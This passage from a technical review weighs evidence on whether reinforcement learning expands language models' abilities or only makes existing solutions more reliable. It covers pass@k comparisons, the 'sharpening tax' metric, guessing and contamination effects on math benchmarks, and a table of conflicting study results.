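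With it, the pretrained models overtook their tuned versions in most settings. On WebShop, an online shopping task, the pretrained Gemma 4 31B solved about 88 percent of tasks at least once, compared with 56 percent for the tuned version. The tuned model solved 26 percent of tasks on every attempt, while the pretrained model solved none that consistently.

Oh and colleagues summarise the loss with a "sharpening tax". For each model, they calculate

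S(K) = average over k < K of (pass@K − pass@k) / (1 − pass@1)

and subtract the tuned model's value from the pretrained model's. The tax was positive in 36 of 42 cases at K = 128. But a positive tax doesn't require any loss of coverage. If a pretrained model solves every task 40 percent of the time, its pass@1 is 40 percent and its pass@2 is 64 percent. A tuned model that always solves 70 percent of tasks and never the rest is ahead on both, yet the tax at K = 2 is 0.4. The pass@k curves are better evidence than the count of 36. The tuned models had also gone through complete and partly undisclosed recipes, so the losses can't be assigned to reinforcement learning.

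The distinction between greater reliability and new ability becomes less useful as tasks get longer, because training that only makes each step more reliable can make a practically impossible task possible. Suppose a task fails if any step fails. With 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time succeeds about 1 percent of the time, and has a 77 percent chance of at least one success in 128 attempts. With 100 steps, its chance of at least one success in 128 attempts falls to about three in 100 million, while a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time would have a 53 percent chance.

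AI systems have recently solved long-open problems in mathematics, which shows how much trained models can do on long tasks. Determining how much reinforcement learning contributed to these results would require testing the pretrained models with the same tools and the same number of attempts.

### Guesses, missed solutions and leaked problems

Most mathematics tests check only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem have a 64 percent chance of including the right one. Models don't guess evenly, but a model whose wrong answers vary more will hit the right number by luck more often. This favours pretrained models, since reinforcement learning usually makes a model's final answers less varied.

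Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the models' solutions to the hardest problems they had solved. On GSM8K, the pretrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were five of six for the pretrained model and four of six for the trained model. They also removed the AIME problems that a model could answer by guessing without reasoning, and the curves still crossed.

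Their standard for valid reasoning may have been generous. One of the two solutions they print as correct gives the sum of four numbers as 1,924 instead of 2,024, then writes 805 instead of 905, and reaches the right answer only because the two mistakes cancel. Programming tests are harder to pass by luck and showed the same crossing, but those comparisons started from models that had already been tuned.

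When a study gives a model only a few attempts at a problem, a solution that looks new after training may have been fairly common beforehand. If the model fails all n attempts, the 95 percent upper limit on its chance of success per attempt is roughly 3/n for large n. The exact limit is 17 percent for a problem unsolved in 16 attempts, as in KARL, 9 percent for 32 attempts, 0.3 percent for 1,024 and about 0.04 percent for 8,192.

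Leaked test problems also distort the comparison. If a pretrained model has memorised some solutions, it will produce them given enough attempts, and reinforcement learning will appear only to retrieve them. Results for Qwen models on MATH-500 may therefore understate what reinforcement learning can add on unfamiliar tasks and overstate how much it improves reasoning.

### Conditions that account for the disagreement

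The studies differ in their starting models and in how long they gave those models to catch up.

| Study | Starting model | Most attempts | Result with the most attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, mathematics | Pretrained | 1,024 | Starting model usually ahead |
| Yue and colleagues, code and images | Tuned | Hundreds | Starting model usually ahead |
| Wu and colleagues, ProRL models | Tuned on a larger model's answers | 16,384 | Trained model lost more than it gained |
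| Verma | Apparently tuned | 64 | Trained model behind by one problem |
| Bansal and colleagues, direct | Pretrained | 32 | Trained model ahead |
| Bansal and colleagues, after SFT | Tuned | 32 | Trained model slightly behind |
| *KARL* | Tuned | 16 | Trained model's best score higher |

The two favourable results in the table stop at 32 attempts or fewer, but many of the crossings in mathematics occurred at higher numbers of attempts. The experiment with rewriting rules is the main exception, because its pretrained network rarely succeeded even with far more attempts.

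Whether reinforcement learning produces new solutions also depends on the starting model's success rate. If the rate is moderate, the starting model would have found the same solutions given many attempts. If it is close to zero, training may run into the base model barrier. Training is most likely to produce new solutions when the rate is between these two levels.

More informative rewards can widen this range. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a tuned model, on one AIME problem that it initially solved 4 percent of the time. A right-or-wrong reward raised this to 10 percent, and partial credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92 percent. The starting model would almost certainly have found a correct answer within 128 attempts, although they present the result as learning beyond its abilities. The partial credit also depended on knowing the solution in advance. When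 they first trained the model to avoid the answer, reducing its success rate to zero, partial credit improved the intermediate steps but never produced the correct answer.

Longer training on a fixed set of mathematics problems steadily reduced the number of problems that Qwen2.5-7B could solve in 256 attempts. Longer training helps more when it includes varied tasks, resets and problems that combine several skills, although the ProRL models still lost some ability under such training.

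Pretraining data may matter more than any of these choices. When Bansal and colleagues added 10 billion tokens, mostly mathematics and reasoning, to the pretraining of their 1B model, reinforcement learning improved its MATH scores far more than it had without those tokens. Making the model four times larger raised its scores both before and after reinforcement learning, but did not increase the gain from reinforcement learning.
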